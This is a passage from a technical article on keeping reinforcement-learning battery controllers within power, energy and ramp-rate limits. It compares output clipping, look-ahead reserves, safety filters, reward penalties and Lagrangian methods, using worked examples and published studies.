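All three are identical for ordinary numbers, so normal tests would not reveal the difference.

Incremental decoding fares worse because it relies on the squashed output being between −1 and 1 to enforce the ramp-rate limit, and it clips only to the power bounds. In the version shown earlier, a NaN becomes −1,000 kW. A battery charging at 400 kW would switch to full discharge, changing its power by seven times the permitted amount.

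A NaN that gets through also causes a problem at the next step, when it becomes the previous set-point. Calculating L and U as in the earlier pseudocode then drops the ramp terms, so the permitted interval widens to the full power range.

An autonomous race car crashed in 2020 after its steering signal became NaN (not a number), according to a team engineer's account in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020). The signal became NaN during a preparatory lap with a human driver, and the steering locked fully to the right. When the car got permission to drive itself, it accelerated normally and hit a wall. The team's software validated only numeric values, so it did not catch the NaN. The NaN appeared on the monitors among about 1,500 other values, but the operators were watching the warning indicators, which were all green.

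The fix is one line of code that runs before decoding and repeats the previous set-point if the raw output isn't a finite number. The check should exclude infinity as well as NaN. Tanh maps infinity to 1, but the squashing function of Liao and colleagues, z / √(1 + z²), returns NaN because it divides infinity by infinity.

### Where to put the clip

The same few lines of code can run in the controller, the training simulator, or the device's firmware (the software built into the converter).

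Putting the clip only in the simulator is risky. Markgraf and colleagues describe the result as "an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment". Every command that reaches the simulated battery is legal, so the training records contain no violations. But the policy may be returning illegal commands all the time, and nothing corrects them once it runs a real battery without the clip. The guarantee for robots in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise applies only to a policy deployed with its shield, and only if the robot starts in a state from which the shield has a safe response.

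Engineers can lose the clip when they move a policy from one program to another. Stable Baselines3's *Exporting models*, a guide for a widely used library of training algorithms, warns that its example export leaves out the step that clips or rescales the output. For a policy trained with PPO, one of the library's algorithms, the library would clip an output of 1.5 to 1, but the exported policy passes on 1.5. If the receiving program multiplies that by 1,000 kW, the set-point is 1,500 kW. With soft actor-critic, the exported output is already between −1 and 1 but still needs scaling, and a program that reads 0.9 as kilowatts leaves the battery almost idle. The omitted step concerns only the fixed range of outputs, so engineers have to move a ramp-rate clip inside the simulator separately.

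Putting the decoding in the controller's code, and using the same code for training and operation, avoids this. A clip in the firmware covers more because it applies to commands from any source, including a replacement policy or an engineer's laptop. It can also run many times a second and use the converter's maximum at that moment, so it handles derating and jumps between commands. But the firmware may not contain limits from outside the device, such as a seasonal range in a connection agreement. If its limits are tighter than the simulator's, the power stays within the limits, but the battery behaves differently from the one the policy trained on. Clipping in both the controller and the firmware gives the operator a backstop if one clip fails.

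A simulator can appear to enforce every limit and still hide violations if it clips the stored energy but not the power. Suppose the example battery is 2% full, so it holds 40 kWh, and the policy discharges it at 1,000 kW for five minutes. This delivers 83.3 kWh but, after losses, requires 87.7 kWh of stored energy, which is 47.7 kWh more than the battery holds. The simulator sets the stored energy to zero and still credits the policy with the full 83.3 kWh. No violation appears in the log because the state of charge never goes below zero, and training will reinforce the behaviour because the policy earns money for electricity that a real battery could not supply.

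Pan and colleagues avoid this by clipping the battery's power to what the stored energy allows before they update the state of charge. They also report violations separately from the reward, so a high reward can't hide them. In the battery task of *SafeOR-Gym*, the simulator clips commands and states that exceed their limits, but it records and penalizes each excess. Both designs leave evidence of how often the policy depended on clipping.

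### Legal commands can still be expensive

A controller can obey the limits and still give poor commands. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* tested a learned controller on a full year of data from a commercial building in Portugal with solar panels. A clip kept the simulated 200 kWh battery's power within the physical limits. Over the year, the site paid €1,283.55 more than it would have with no battery.

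The battery charged and discharged unnecessarily and at the wrong times of day. On the same data, a much simpler controller, which planned each day as if demand and sunshine would match the previous day's, saved €7,675.47, or 99.2% of the savings possible with perfect foresight. The researchers attribute the learned controller's poor result to its limited observations, its reward design, and its small training set.

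### Delay and oscillation

The ramp-rate limit also causes delay. If the target power swings smoothly between −1,000 and 1,000 kW once an hour, it changes by about 105 kW per minute at its steepest, but the example battery can manage only 40. The battery's power therefore rises and falls at its maximum rate, tracing a triangle wave between −600 and 600 kW. It reverses direction only when it meets the target, about nine minutes after the target peaks.

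If the target swings by only 300 kW in each direction, it changes by at most about 31 kW per minute, so the ramp-rate limit has no effect. The delay appears only when the swings are large.

The delay can do harm in a feedback loop, where the battery's power affects the measurement the controller responds to. For example, a controller might discharge the battery when the local voltage is low and charge it when the voltage is high. If the battery reaches full discharge power several minutes late, the voltage may already have recovered, and the discharge pushes it too high. The controller then starts to charge, again too late, and the voltage can keep swinging. This risk is lower for a battery that follows market prices, because one battery barely affects the price.

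In an aircraft, the actuators that move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick have a limited speed. *Handling actuator magnitude and rate saturation in uncertain over-actuated systems* (2020) explains that this limit acts like a time delay and can lead to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections keep the aircraft swinging. Strong reactions by the pilot add to the risk. By the same logic, a policy whose output responds sharply to small changes in its measurements is riskier behind a ramp-rate limit. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) warns that the oscillations can, in the worst case, end in a loss of controlled flight, and notes that a filter added to handle the limits brings further lag.

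*Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs* (2017) studies such oscillations in a model of the X-15, a piloted research aircraft. The model includes the pilot's reaction delay and an actuator of limited speed. The oscillations are "hidden" in that a small disturbance from steady flight does not set them off, but a different starting condition can. A learned controller could likewise pass every test with small disturbances and still oscillate after a large one.

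Limits can cause a second kind of delay, called integrator windup. Many traditional controllers add up past errors and increase their command as the sum grows. If the device has reached its maximum, the error persists and the sum keeps growing without effect. When the error reverses, the device doesn't respond until the sum has shrunk enough.

Incremental decoding also accumulates, because each set-point is the previous one plus a change. Clipping the set-point to the power bounds stops the accumulation at those bounds, but not at a limit they leave out. If the converter is derated to 600 kW and the bounds don't reflect this, the set-point can climb to 800 and then 1,000 kW while the battery stays at 600 kW. If the policy then reduces power as fast as it can, the next set-points are 800, 600 and 400 kW. Only the third changes the battery's power, so the reduction starts ten minutes late.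 If the decoding starts from the measured power instead, the first reduction goes straight to 400 kW.

Training with the ramp-rate limit in the simulator can teach a policy to act earlier, but stability needs a separate proof. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) builds the command limits into the controller with tanh so that training can concentrate on the conditions for stability. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) uses a scaled tanh to keep the torque of a pendulum-balancing controller within its limit. Proving stability takes much more work. To establish that the pendulum's possible motions converge, the paper divides the pendulum's states into 256 regions, calculates bounds for each, and uses a finer division whenever training fails to meet the conditions.

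## When do a device's limits leave no permitted set-point?

A battery with fixed power and ramp-rate limits can always repeat its last set-point. If its stored energy is also limited, the maximum discharge power falls as the battery empties. The last set-point can then exceed that maximum, and if the ramp-rate limit prevents the battery from reducing its power far enough in one step, no set-point is permitted.

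### How a battery runs out of permitted set-points

Suppose the example battery has no losses and is discharging at 1,000 kW. It has 150 kWh left above its floor, the lowest stored energy its controller allows. The policy reduces the power as fast as the ramp-rate limit permits, by 200 kW per five-minute step.

| Step | Discharging power | Energy used | Energy left above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
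| 1 | 800 kW | 66.7 kWh | 83.3 kWh |
| 2 | 600 kW | 50.0 kWh | 33.3 kWh |
| 3 | 400 kW | 33.3 kWh | 0 kWh |
| 4 | No permitted value | | |

At the fourth step, the ramp-rate limit requires the battery to discharge at 200 kW or more, but the energy limit allows no discharge, so L is 0 and U is −200 kW. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) gives the general test for a single command: a legal value exists only if the largest lower bound does not exceed the smallest upper bound.

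No other set-points would have helped, because the battery was already reducing its output as fast as the ramp-rate limit allowed. Staying at 1,000 kW for one more step would also have been permitted, but it would have made things worse. The battery would have had 66.7 kWh left, enough for exactly one step at 800 kW. It would then have been empty while the ramp-rate limit still required at least 600 kW.

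A controller that picks from a list of power levels can also be left with no permitted choice. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage*, train a policy that chooses among 21 levels each hour for a 2.5 MW, 10 MWh battery. A mask first removes the levels that would break the energy, derating or ramp-rate limits. The power may change by at most 0.5 MW per hour. If the battery reaches its energy floor while discharging at 2.5 MW, the ramp limit therefore allows only further discharge, which the energy limit forbids, so the mask removes all 21 levels. Chen and colleagues recorded no ramp violations with the mask in place, but they claim no formal guarantee. In one of their two test periods, the battery moved only about 2.2 MWh in two weeks, so it had little opportunity to reach that state.

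### The look-ahead limit

To avoid the dead end, the controller has to keep enough energy in reserve to ramp down. Suppose the battery discharges at n·r for one step, where r is the largest permitted change, and then reduces its power by r at every step. The powers are n·r, (n − 1)·r and so on down to r, and then zero. Together they use:

r · Δt · (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = r · Δt · n(n + 1)/2

For the example battery, r · Δt is 16.7 kWh. At a discharge of 1,000 kW, n is 5, so the battery needs 15 times 16.7 kWh, or 250 kWh. At 800 kW it needs 166.7 kWh, so 150 kWh was too little even with an immediate reduction to that level.

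A discharging power d that is not a multiple of r leads to the series d, d − r, d − 2r and so on, for as long as the terms are positive. If m is d/r rounded down, the energy required is:

W(d) = Δt · [(m + 1) · d − r · m(m + 1)/2]

With 150 kWh above the floor, the largest d that satisfies this is 750 kW. This is the look-ahead limit, a tighter bound on the present set-point which ensures that a permitted set-point will still exist later. Call it D, and let C be the corresponding limit for charging, calculated from the room left below the battery's maximum energy. The decoding then uses:

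L = max(p_min, u_prev − r, −D)

U = min(p_max, u_prev + r, C)

These replace the plain energy limits, because W(d) already includes the energy for the present step.

If the battery starts with enough energy and enough room for its initial power, and the power bounds stay fixed, the interval is now never empty. Suppose the controller has just chosen to discharge at d, so the stored energy was at least W(d). The step uses d · Δt, which leaves at least W(d) − d · Δt = W(d − r), the energy required to discharge at d − r. The next step therefore has at least one permitted set-point. Once d is no larger than r, the battery can go to idle, which uses no energy. The same argument applies to charging.

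Losses change the reserves slightly. With efficiencies of 0.95, discharging at full power requires about 263 kWh of stored energy, and charging at full power requires about 238 kWh of free capacity.

The ramp-rate limit has a much larger effect. At 10% of rated power per minute, the example battery needs a 125 kWh reserve to run at full power. At 1% per minute, which some German distribution operators have proposed, it needs 875 kWh. Even if the battery is allowed to use all 2,000 kWh of its capacity, it could then discharge at full power only above a state of charge of about 44%, and charge at full power only below about 56%.

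The reserve is roughly the area of a triangle, or half the power times the ramp time. The US National Rural Electric Cooperative Association (NRECA, 2016) gives this as a rule of thumb for the energy needed to cover a uniform drop in solar power. For the example battery, half of 1,000 kW times 25 minutes is 208 kWh. The other 42 kWh come from holding each set-point for a full five minutes before stepping down.

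The same formula gives braking distance if distance replaces stored energy, speed replaces power, and the brakes' deceleration replaces the ramp-rate limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses it to find the highest safe speed for a spacecraft approaching an obstacle. The paper also describes a system on F-16 fighter jets based on the same idea. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn and the jet went into a dive. The system detected an imminent collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

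### The states from which a battery can keep its limits for ever

Whether the battery can stay within its limits depends on its stored energy and its previous set-point. If it has just discharged at n·r, it can go no lower than (n − 1)·r in the next step, so it needs at least r · Δt · n(n − 1)/2 of stored energy above its minimum to ramp down to zero. After a step at 1,000 kW, this is 166.7 kWh. With less, the battery is certain to violate a limit, even though it has not done so yet.

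Control theorists call a set of states control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted command keeps the system in the set. The largest such set within the limits is the viability kernel. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour to show that a system can obey a limit without being safe. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but it lies outside the viability kernel because no permitted command can prevent the crash.

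Decoding can guarantee the limits only if it keeps the battery inside this set, because every sequence of set-points that starts outside it ends in a violation. Clipping to the present limits can still let the battery leave the set. For example, if the battery has just discharged at 1,000 kW and has 200 kWh above its floor, the plain energy limit allows another step at 1,000 kW. That would leave 116.7 kWh, less than the 166.7 kWh then needed to stay in the set. The look-ahead limit permits at most 880 kW.

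The set has a simple formula for one battery, but rarely for more complicated systems. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, explain that the most thorough method calculates the set on a grid of states, which takes exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. A predictive safety filter avoids this calculation by planning at every step. It accepts the policy's command if it can find a permitted sequence of later commands that brings the system to a small region known to be safe, and otherwise changes the command as little as possible.

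The example battery's controller could do the same by simulating the ramp-down to idle for each proposed set-point. Unlike the formula, this would also handle an efficiency that varies with power. Engineers use the same reasoning to calculate limits for robot arms, and one microgrid shield uses a nine-minute lookahead.

A controller must look further ahead when its device responds more slowly. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a household with a battery and a heat pump, with limits on the state of charge and the room temperature. Its safe set contains states from which the controller can bring the household back within those limits in one step, but the example battery can need five steps to stop.

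### When the limits depend on weather or demand

So far, only the controller's own choices have moved the limits. If weather or demand can also move them, the safe set has to allow for every possible change in either. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which concerns spacecraft orientation, requires that from each state in the set, some control keeps the system within its limits for every disturbance in an allowed range. If the weather goes outside that range, the guarantee no longer holds and the interval of permitted set-points can be empty.

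Suppose the example battery shares a 1,500 kW grid connection with a factory that normally draws 400 kW but can jump to 900 kW. If the battery is charging at 1,000 kW when the factory's demand jumps, it must drop to 600 kW at once, but the ramp-rate limit only lets it drop to 800 kW. The controller can prevent this by never charging above 800 kW, even when the connection has spare capacity.

For the 1,000 kW solar plant described earlier, the worst case is a cloud that removes all its output in a minute. If the plant was sending 1,000 kW to the grid and may reduce this by at most 100 kW per minute, its battery has to supply 900 kW in the first minute, 800 kW in the next, and so on. Ignoring losses, the battery needs 75 kWh of stored energy and a 900 kW converter.

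If the battery holds less than 75 kWh, the controller can still keep the guarantee by sending less power to the grid. With 20 kWh in reserve, for example, it could ramp down from at most 540 kW. The rest of the solar power can charge the battery, or the plant can reduce its solar output (curtailment). Curtailment also works when the battery is full and the sun is strong, but it wastes energy and cannot replace solar power lost to a cloud.

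Real clouds take time to cross a plant, so a large plant needs less storage for its size. Marcos, Storkél and colleagues, in *Storage requirements for PV power ramp-rate control*, studied a year of five-second measurements from a 38.5 MW plant at Amaraleja in Portugal. They model the worst cloud as an exponential fall from full power to 10%. Its time constant τ, in seconds, is about 0.042 times the plant's shortest side in metres, minus 0.5. If P is the plant's power and T is the time the ramp-rate limit requires for the same fall, the battery must supply about:

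E = 0.9 · P · (T/2 − τ)

The battery's energy capacity is double this amount because the next change could be up or down. With a ramp-rate limit of 10% per minute, a 1.1 MW section of the plant needs a battery rated at 928 kW and 145 kWh, while the whole plant needs one rated at 20.4 MW and 3,773 kWh. The battery's power is therefore 84% of the section's rating, but only 53% of the whole plant's.

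The formula assumes that the battery recovers between clouds. In a one-year simulation of the 1.1 MW section, a battery that recharged only at night needed 451 kWh, while one that continually moved back towards a reference level, within the ramp-rate limit, needed 124 kWh.

Contracts can also define the worst case. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, pays battery operators to respond to changes in grid frequency. According to Modo Energy (2024), a battery must be able to deliver its full contracted power for 15, 30 or 60 minutes, depending on the service. A 1,000 kW contract therefore requires 250, 500 or 1,000 kWh. Offering the 60-minute service in both directions would require 1,000 kWh of stored energy and 1,000 kWh of room to charge, which together equal the example battery's entire capacity.

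### A learned controller for solar smoothing

Omidi and colleagues studied how large a solar plant's battery has to be when a learned controller runs it. With s, g_prev and r as before, P_max for the converter's rating and E for the stored energy in kilowatt-hours, their permitted interval runs from L to U:

L = max(s − g_prev − r, −P_max, −0.5 · (E − E_min)/Δt)

U = min(s − g_prev + r, P_max, (E_max − E)/(0.93 · Δt))

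E_min and E_max are 5% and 95% of capacity. The factors 0.5 and 0.93 are cautious estimates of the discharging and charging efficiencies. With 10 kWh stored above E_min and a one-minute step, the battery may discharge at no more than 300 kW. If its actual efficiency were 0.9, it could discharge at 540 kW. The interval of permitted set-points can therefore be empty even when the battery could have kept the ramp within its limit.

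The interval is also empty if the converter is too small. Suppose the 1,000 kW plant is sending 700 kW to the grid when a cloud cuts its solar power to 100 kW. The battery has to discharge at 500 to 700 kW, which a 400 kW converter cannot do. Omidi and colleagues take an empty interval as a sign that the battery is too small for the site, and they use simulation to find a sufficient size:

1. Choose a power rating and an energy capacity, and run the controller on every recorded day, starting each day at a 50% state of charge.
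2. Record the highest battery power, the largest departure from 50%, and any breach of the ramp-rate limit.
3. Set the power rating to the highest recorded power, and the capacity to twice the largest departure in kilowatt-hours. After a breach, raise any rating that the battery had fully used.
4. Repeat until the power rating settles, because the converter's efficiency depends on its rating.

The policy's inputs include the last 30 minutes of solar power, the state of charge, the highest battery power so far that day, and the permitted interval. The reward discourages high battery power, departures from a 50% state of charge, and new daily peaks. It contains no penalty for breaking the ramp-rate limit.

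The researchers used one-minute measurements from Burlington and Rutland in Vermont and from Shungnak in Alaska. The Burlington data covered eight months, and the data from the other two sites covered a year. They trained the policy on 70% of the days and tested it on the rest. At Rutland, the most variable site, solar output changed by more than 10% of capacity per minute in 5.1% of daylight minutes and fell by as much as 88% in one minute.

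They compared the learned controller with three other methods. A moving average smooths the solar output and makes the battery cover the difference. Reactive control leaves the battery idle unless the ramp-rate limit requires it to act, and then uses as little power as possible. An optimisation with perfect foresight is given the whole day's sunshine in advance, so it estimates how small the battery could be. The table gives the battery size each method needed at a ramp-rate limit of 10% per minute.

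| Solar plant | Moving average | Reactive control | Learned controller | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burlington, 6.1 kW | 3.7 kW, 1.6 kWh | 3.5 kW, 1.2 kWh | 3.14 kW, 0.63 kWh | 1.7 kW, 0.3 kWh |
| Shungnak, 200 kW | 78.8 kW, 57.6 kWh | 72 kW, 31 kWh | 64.5 kW, 15 kWh | 37 kW, 5 kWh |
| Rutland, 510 kW | 384 kW, 194 kWh | 378 kW, 198 kWh | 345 kW, 74 kWh | 189 kW, 46 kWh |

The learned controller reduced peak power by 8.7% to 10.4% and energy capacity by 47.5% to 62.6% compared with reactive control, which picks the value closest to zero from the same permitted interval. The interval keeps both methods within the ramp-rate limit, so the difference in battery size comes from how the learned policy chooses a value within it. The policy starts charging or discharging before a steep change, which spreads the charging or discharging over several minutes. It achieved about a fifth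 of the power reduction possible with perfect foresight and 62% to 82% of the energy reduction.

The energy saving probably overstates what learning adds. The reactive controller had no rule for returning to a 50% state of charge during the day, while the learned controller's reward encouraged it to do so. Marcos and colleagues cut the required capacity of their 1.1 MW section by 73% with a simple recharging rule and no learning. A reactive controller with such a rule would have been a fairer comparison.

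The saving also depends on what batteries are for sale. The learned controller's batteries would have to empty in about 12 to 15 minutes at full power, and large commercial batteries usually take much longer. If the available batteries have a fixed ratio of power to energy, the peak power determines the battery's size, and the saving falls to roughly 9% to 10%. At a looser limit of 20% per minute, the learned controller at Shungnak needed more energy capacity than reactive control.

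Sizing a battery this way gives a weaker guarantee than the decoding does. The decoding works for any network weights, but whether a permitted set-point exists now depends on how the policy has used the battery. A policy trained at Shungnak needed about twice as much capacity at Rutland as the policy trained at Rutland, so with a battery sized for the Rutland policy, it could be left with no permitted set-point.

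New weather poses the same problem. If solar output fell by 88% while the Rutland plant was sending all of it to the grid, the battery would have to supply 398 kW, but the learned controller's battery can supply only 345 kW. That is enough only if the policy has already reduced the power going to the grid. A look-ahead limit based on the worst possible cloud would remove this dependence on the policy, but it would require a larger converter.

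### Which limit should give way?

The decoding returns a set-point even when the interval is empty. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) combines power-type and rate limits as the decoding here does, and assumes that the combined range is not empty. Omidi and colleagues give no fallback rule. Their linear mapping would still return a number between L and U when L exceeds U, and the policy's output would determine which limit the set-point violates. In the opening example, an output of −1 gives 0 kW, which violates the ramp-rate limit, and an output of +1 gives −200 kW, which violates the energy limit.

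Engineers should therefore write the choice into the decoding. A physical limit cannot give way, because an empty battery delivers nothing whatever its set-point. But a floor usually leaves some energy in the battery, and a controller can use it. The battery that started at 1,000 kW with 150 kWh left has at least four ways out:

| Response | Discharging power at each step (kW) | Violation |
|---|---|---|
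| Obey the ramp-rate limit until the floor, then stop | 800, 600, 400, 0 | One change of 400 kW |
| Apply the look-ahead limit immediately | 750, 550, 350, 150, 0 | One change of 250 kW |
| Spread the excess evenly | 780, 560, 340, 120, 0 | Four changes of 220 kW |
| Go below the floor | 800, 600, 400, 200, 0 | 16.7 kWh below the floor |

Acting early makes the ramp violation much smaller, so the look-ahead calculation is useful even after the battery has left its safe set. Going below the floor avoids the ramp violation entirely and uses less than 1% of the battery's capacity. If the floor is only the owner's safety margin, going below it is probably the best choice.

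An optimisation can make the same choice automatically with soft constraints, which allow violations but penalise them. Unlike a penalty term in the training reward, this penalty applies whenever the controller calculates a set-point. Schoellig and colleagues explain that, for convex problems, a large enough penalty proportional to the violation ensures that the controller breaks a limit only when no permitted set-point exists. Such a penalty tends to put the whole violation on the limit that is penalised less heavily. Adding a penalty that grows with the square of the violation favours several small violations over one large one.

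The controller also needs a way to bring the system back when it is outside the safe set. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a filter that uses a second, larger set around the safe one. If the system starts between the two, the filter gradually steers it into the safe set.

The battery's owner can decide how far to go below a voluntary floor, but cannot waive a ramp-rate limit in a connection agreement or grid code. That decision belongs to the grid operator and, in many countries, a regulator. Puerto Rico's rules settle one conflict by giving frequency emergencies priority over the ramp-rate limit. In Britain, NESO's *Dynamic Response Services August 2024 Submission* (2024) proposed removing the maximum ramp rate from its frequency services. The regulator Ofgem decides on changes to these services and approved a later set in 2026,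 according to ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026).

Owners can try to influence the limits before they take effect. When EirGrid, the Irish transmission operator, moved to write its battery requirements into the grid code, a ramp-rate clause emerged as the most significant concern in discussions with the storage industry (EirGrid, 2023). The clause covered rates from 1% to 100% of capacity per minute. To run at full power, the example battery would need a reserve of 875 kWh at 1% per minute and 83 kWh at 100%, where it can stop within a single step.

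If the penalty for a violation is known, the owner can also decide how often to accept one. *Contributions to the size reduction of a battery* (Makibar Puente, Narvarte Fernández and Lorenzo Pigueiras, 2021) builds on a sizing method that weighs the probability of steep changes in solar power against the penalty for breaking the ramp-rate limit. A battery sized this way will sometimes have no permitted set-point, because its owner has judged an occasional penalty cheaper than a larger battery.

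## Do penalty terms in the reward do the job as well?

An engineer can also leave the limits out of the decoding and rely on penalty terms in the training reward. Penalties are easy to add because they change only the reward and work with any training algorithm, but they don't guarantee that the controller will stay within its limits. In three experiments that compared the two approaches, the policies trained with penalties broke their limits more often, performed worse, or both.

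### How large should the penalty be?

Suppose the connection agreement caps the example battery's discharge at 900 kW for the summer, while its converter can still deliver 1,000 kW. During a price spike of €3 per kWh, the battery can earn an extra €25 by exceeding the cap by 100 kW for five minutes, which sells another 8.3 kWh. If the reward subtracts €10 per violation, the battery still gains €15. Breaking the cap is profitable at any price above €1.20 per kWh, unless the energy would earn more later. Better training would not help, because the policy with the highest reward breaks the cap.

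A much larger penalty has the opposite effect. If the exploration noise has a standard deviation of 50 kW, a policy that aims for exactly 900 kW exceeds the cap half the time. The table shows which average power earns the most at €3 per kWh for different penalties.

| Penalty per violation | Best average discharge | Steps above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | The converter's maximum | Nearly all |
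| €100 | 824 kW | 6% |
| €1,000 | 768 kW | 0.4% |
| €10,000 | 730 kW | 0.03% |

With a penalty of €10,000, the policy stays 170 kW below the cap and gives up about €42 in each such step. Many algorithms reduce the noise during training, which lets the policy move closer to the cap, but only if it tries higher powers again after learning to avoid them. With a clip at 900 kW, the policy could request any higher power and the battery would deliver exactly 900 kW.

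Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, found the same trade-off in simulated power networks. In one of their two tasks, a policy set the power of 42 generators to meet demand cheaply without overloading lines or pushing voltages out of range. They trained each version ten times. The smaller penalty gave the lowest costs and the most violations in both tasks. With a penalty ten times larger, about 0.13% of test cases in the generator task still had a violation, and costs were higher.

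Another reward counted cost only when the policy met every limit. Its strictest version had the fewest violations overall and the highest costs. It was also unstable, with two of the ten training runs in the generator task producing policies that broke a limit in 26% and 69% of test cases.

Finding a good weight usually takes repeated training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a search that took seven full training runs to make a neural network meet a size target. They also object to fixed penalties on grounds of accountability. An auditor can check a limit of 900 kW, and raising it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

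### Letting the training set the weight

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight during training. The engineer chooses how much violation to tolerate on average. The weight rises while the measured average is above this threshold and falls while it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the weight a learned price of violation. If λ is the weight in euros per kilowatt of excess, the update after each round of training is:

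λ ← max(0, λ + η · (c − d))

Here c is the average excess per step in the latest round, d is the tolerated average, and η sets how fast the weight changes.

This makes tuning easier. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, both as fixed weights and as η. None of the fixed weights hit the target, while 15 of the 20 values of η did. At the target, the Lagrangian classifier was 84% accurate, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. Each Lagrangian run took only about 5% longer.

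The weight can oscillate, though. Suppose η is 0.01, the tolerated average is 1 kW and the policy exceeds the cap by 6 kW on average. The weight then rises by €0.05 per round. At €3 per kWh, an extra kilowatt earns €0.25 per step, so violations become unprofitable after six rounds, when the weight reaches €0.30. If the policy now stops exceeding the cap, the weight falls by €0.01 per round. Six rounds later it is €0.24, so violations are profitable again.

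Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the penalty weight adds up past errors, as integral control does, so it reacts late and overshoots. They added terms that respond to the present violation and to how fast it is changing, which damped the oscillations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still found oscillations and frequent violations with that approach. Their update rule reduced violations by up to 74%.

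Even when the weight settles, the method limits only the average excess across steps. An average excess of 1 kW over the battery's 288 daily steps adds up to 288 kW, so the policy could exceed the cap by 100 kW in two steps and by 88 kW in a third. It would earn most by doing so when prices are highest, which may be when the grid is under most strain.

A method can also lower the average cost while making the worst episodes worse. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the safety costs of several methods while they trained a simulated car to reach goals. The method of Stooke and colleagues had a mean cost of 13.7, compared with 19.9 for a learner that ignored safety. But its worst 1% of episodes had costs above 83, compared with 68 for the learner that ignored safety.

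Setting the tolerated average, d, to zero does not make the method enforce the limit at every step. The measured excess is never negative, so with d at zero the weight can rise but never fall. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this outcome in a building-control experiment where some episodes started with the building already outside its comfort range, so no policy could avoid all violations. In all ten runs, the weight rose to its preset maximum, 50 times the largest fixed weight tested. The two Lagrangian policies still left 7.5 and 12.7 kelvin-hours of discomfort (degrees outside the range multiplied by hours), compared with 4.3 for a controller that solved an optimisation with the comfort limits as constraints.

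To enforce the limits at every step, a reward penalty would need a separate weight for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second neural network to supply these weights. The usual update makes that network oscillate severely, so the paper's method adds a quadratic penalty to stabilize it.

### When a penalty is enough in theory

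As with soft constraints, a penalty proportional to the size of the violation can make the best policy obey the limit. Its weight only has to exceed the shadow price, which is the extra reward the controller could earn if the limit were one unit looser. For the battery at €3 per kWh, the shadow price is at most €0.25 per kilowatt per step. With a weight of €0.30, each kilowatt above the cap lowers the reward by at least €0.05, so the best set-point is exactly 900 kW. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prove versions of this result for policy training, showing that the penalised and constrained problems have the same best solutions above a finite weight.

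Whether a penalty keeps the controller within the cap depends on the penalty's shape. With a quadratic penalty, exceeding the cap by v kilowatts adds 0.25 · v − w · v² to the reward, which is highest at v = 0.125/w. That value is above zero for every weight w, so a small enough violation always increases the reward. With w at 0.01, the best policy exceeds the cap by 12.5 kW.

Penalising the whole limited quantity, rather than only the excess, can fail at every penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε, but no value of c makes the penalty c · sin x produce it. Any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which is further below the limit than necessary.

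The weight also has to be large enough to deter violations at the highest price that will occur. If the price reached €30 per kWh, the shadow price would rise to €2.50, and a weight of €0.30 would no longer be enough.

Some violations become unavoidable before they happen, as when a battery has too little energy left to ramp down. The penalty must then be large enough to outweigh earlier rewards even after discounting. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that some finite penalty is enough, as is any larger one, if the failure always follows within some fixed number of steps T. But the required size grows with 1/γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor. For a failure 50 steps away, this factor is about 1.05 if γ is 0.999 and about 194 if γ is 0.9. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a similar bound for a learner that predicts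 several steps ahead.

These proofs concern the best possible policy, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues note that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. They also cite a benchmark in which simple penalties outperformed a specialised algorithm and produced policies that met their constraints.

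They identify another problem with the Lagrangian method when it tolerates some violation. At exactly the right penalty weight, legal and illegal choices can give the same reward. For the battery, a weight of €0.25 cancels the revenue from each extra kilowatt, so every set-point from 900 to 1,000 kW gives the same reward and training does not favor the legal one.

A theorem about penalty terms applies only to the best policy, and only in situations that the reward accounts for. A limit enforced when the controller's output is decoded into an action does not depend on how good the policy is or what the reward covers.

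### A robot arm at its limits

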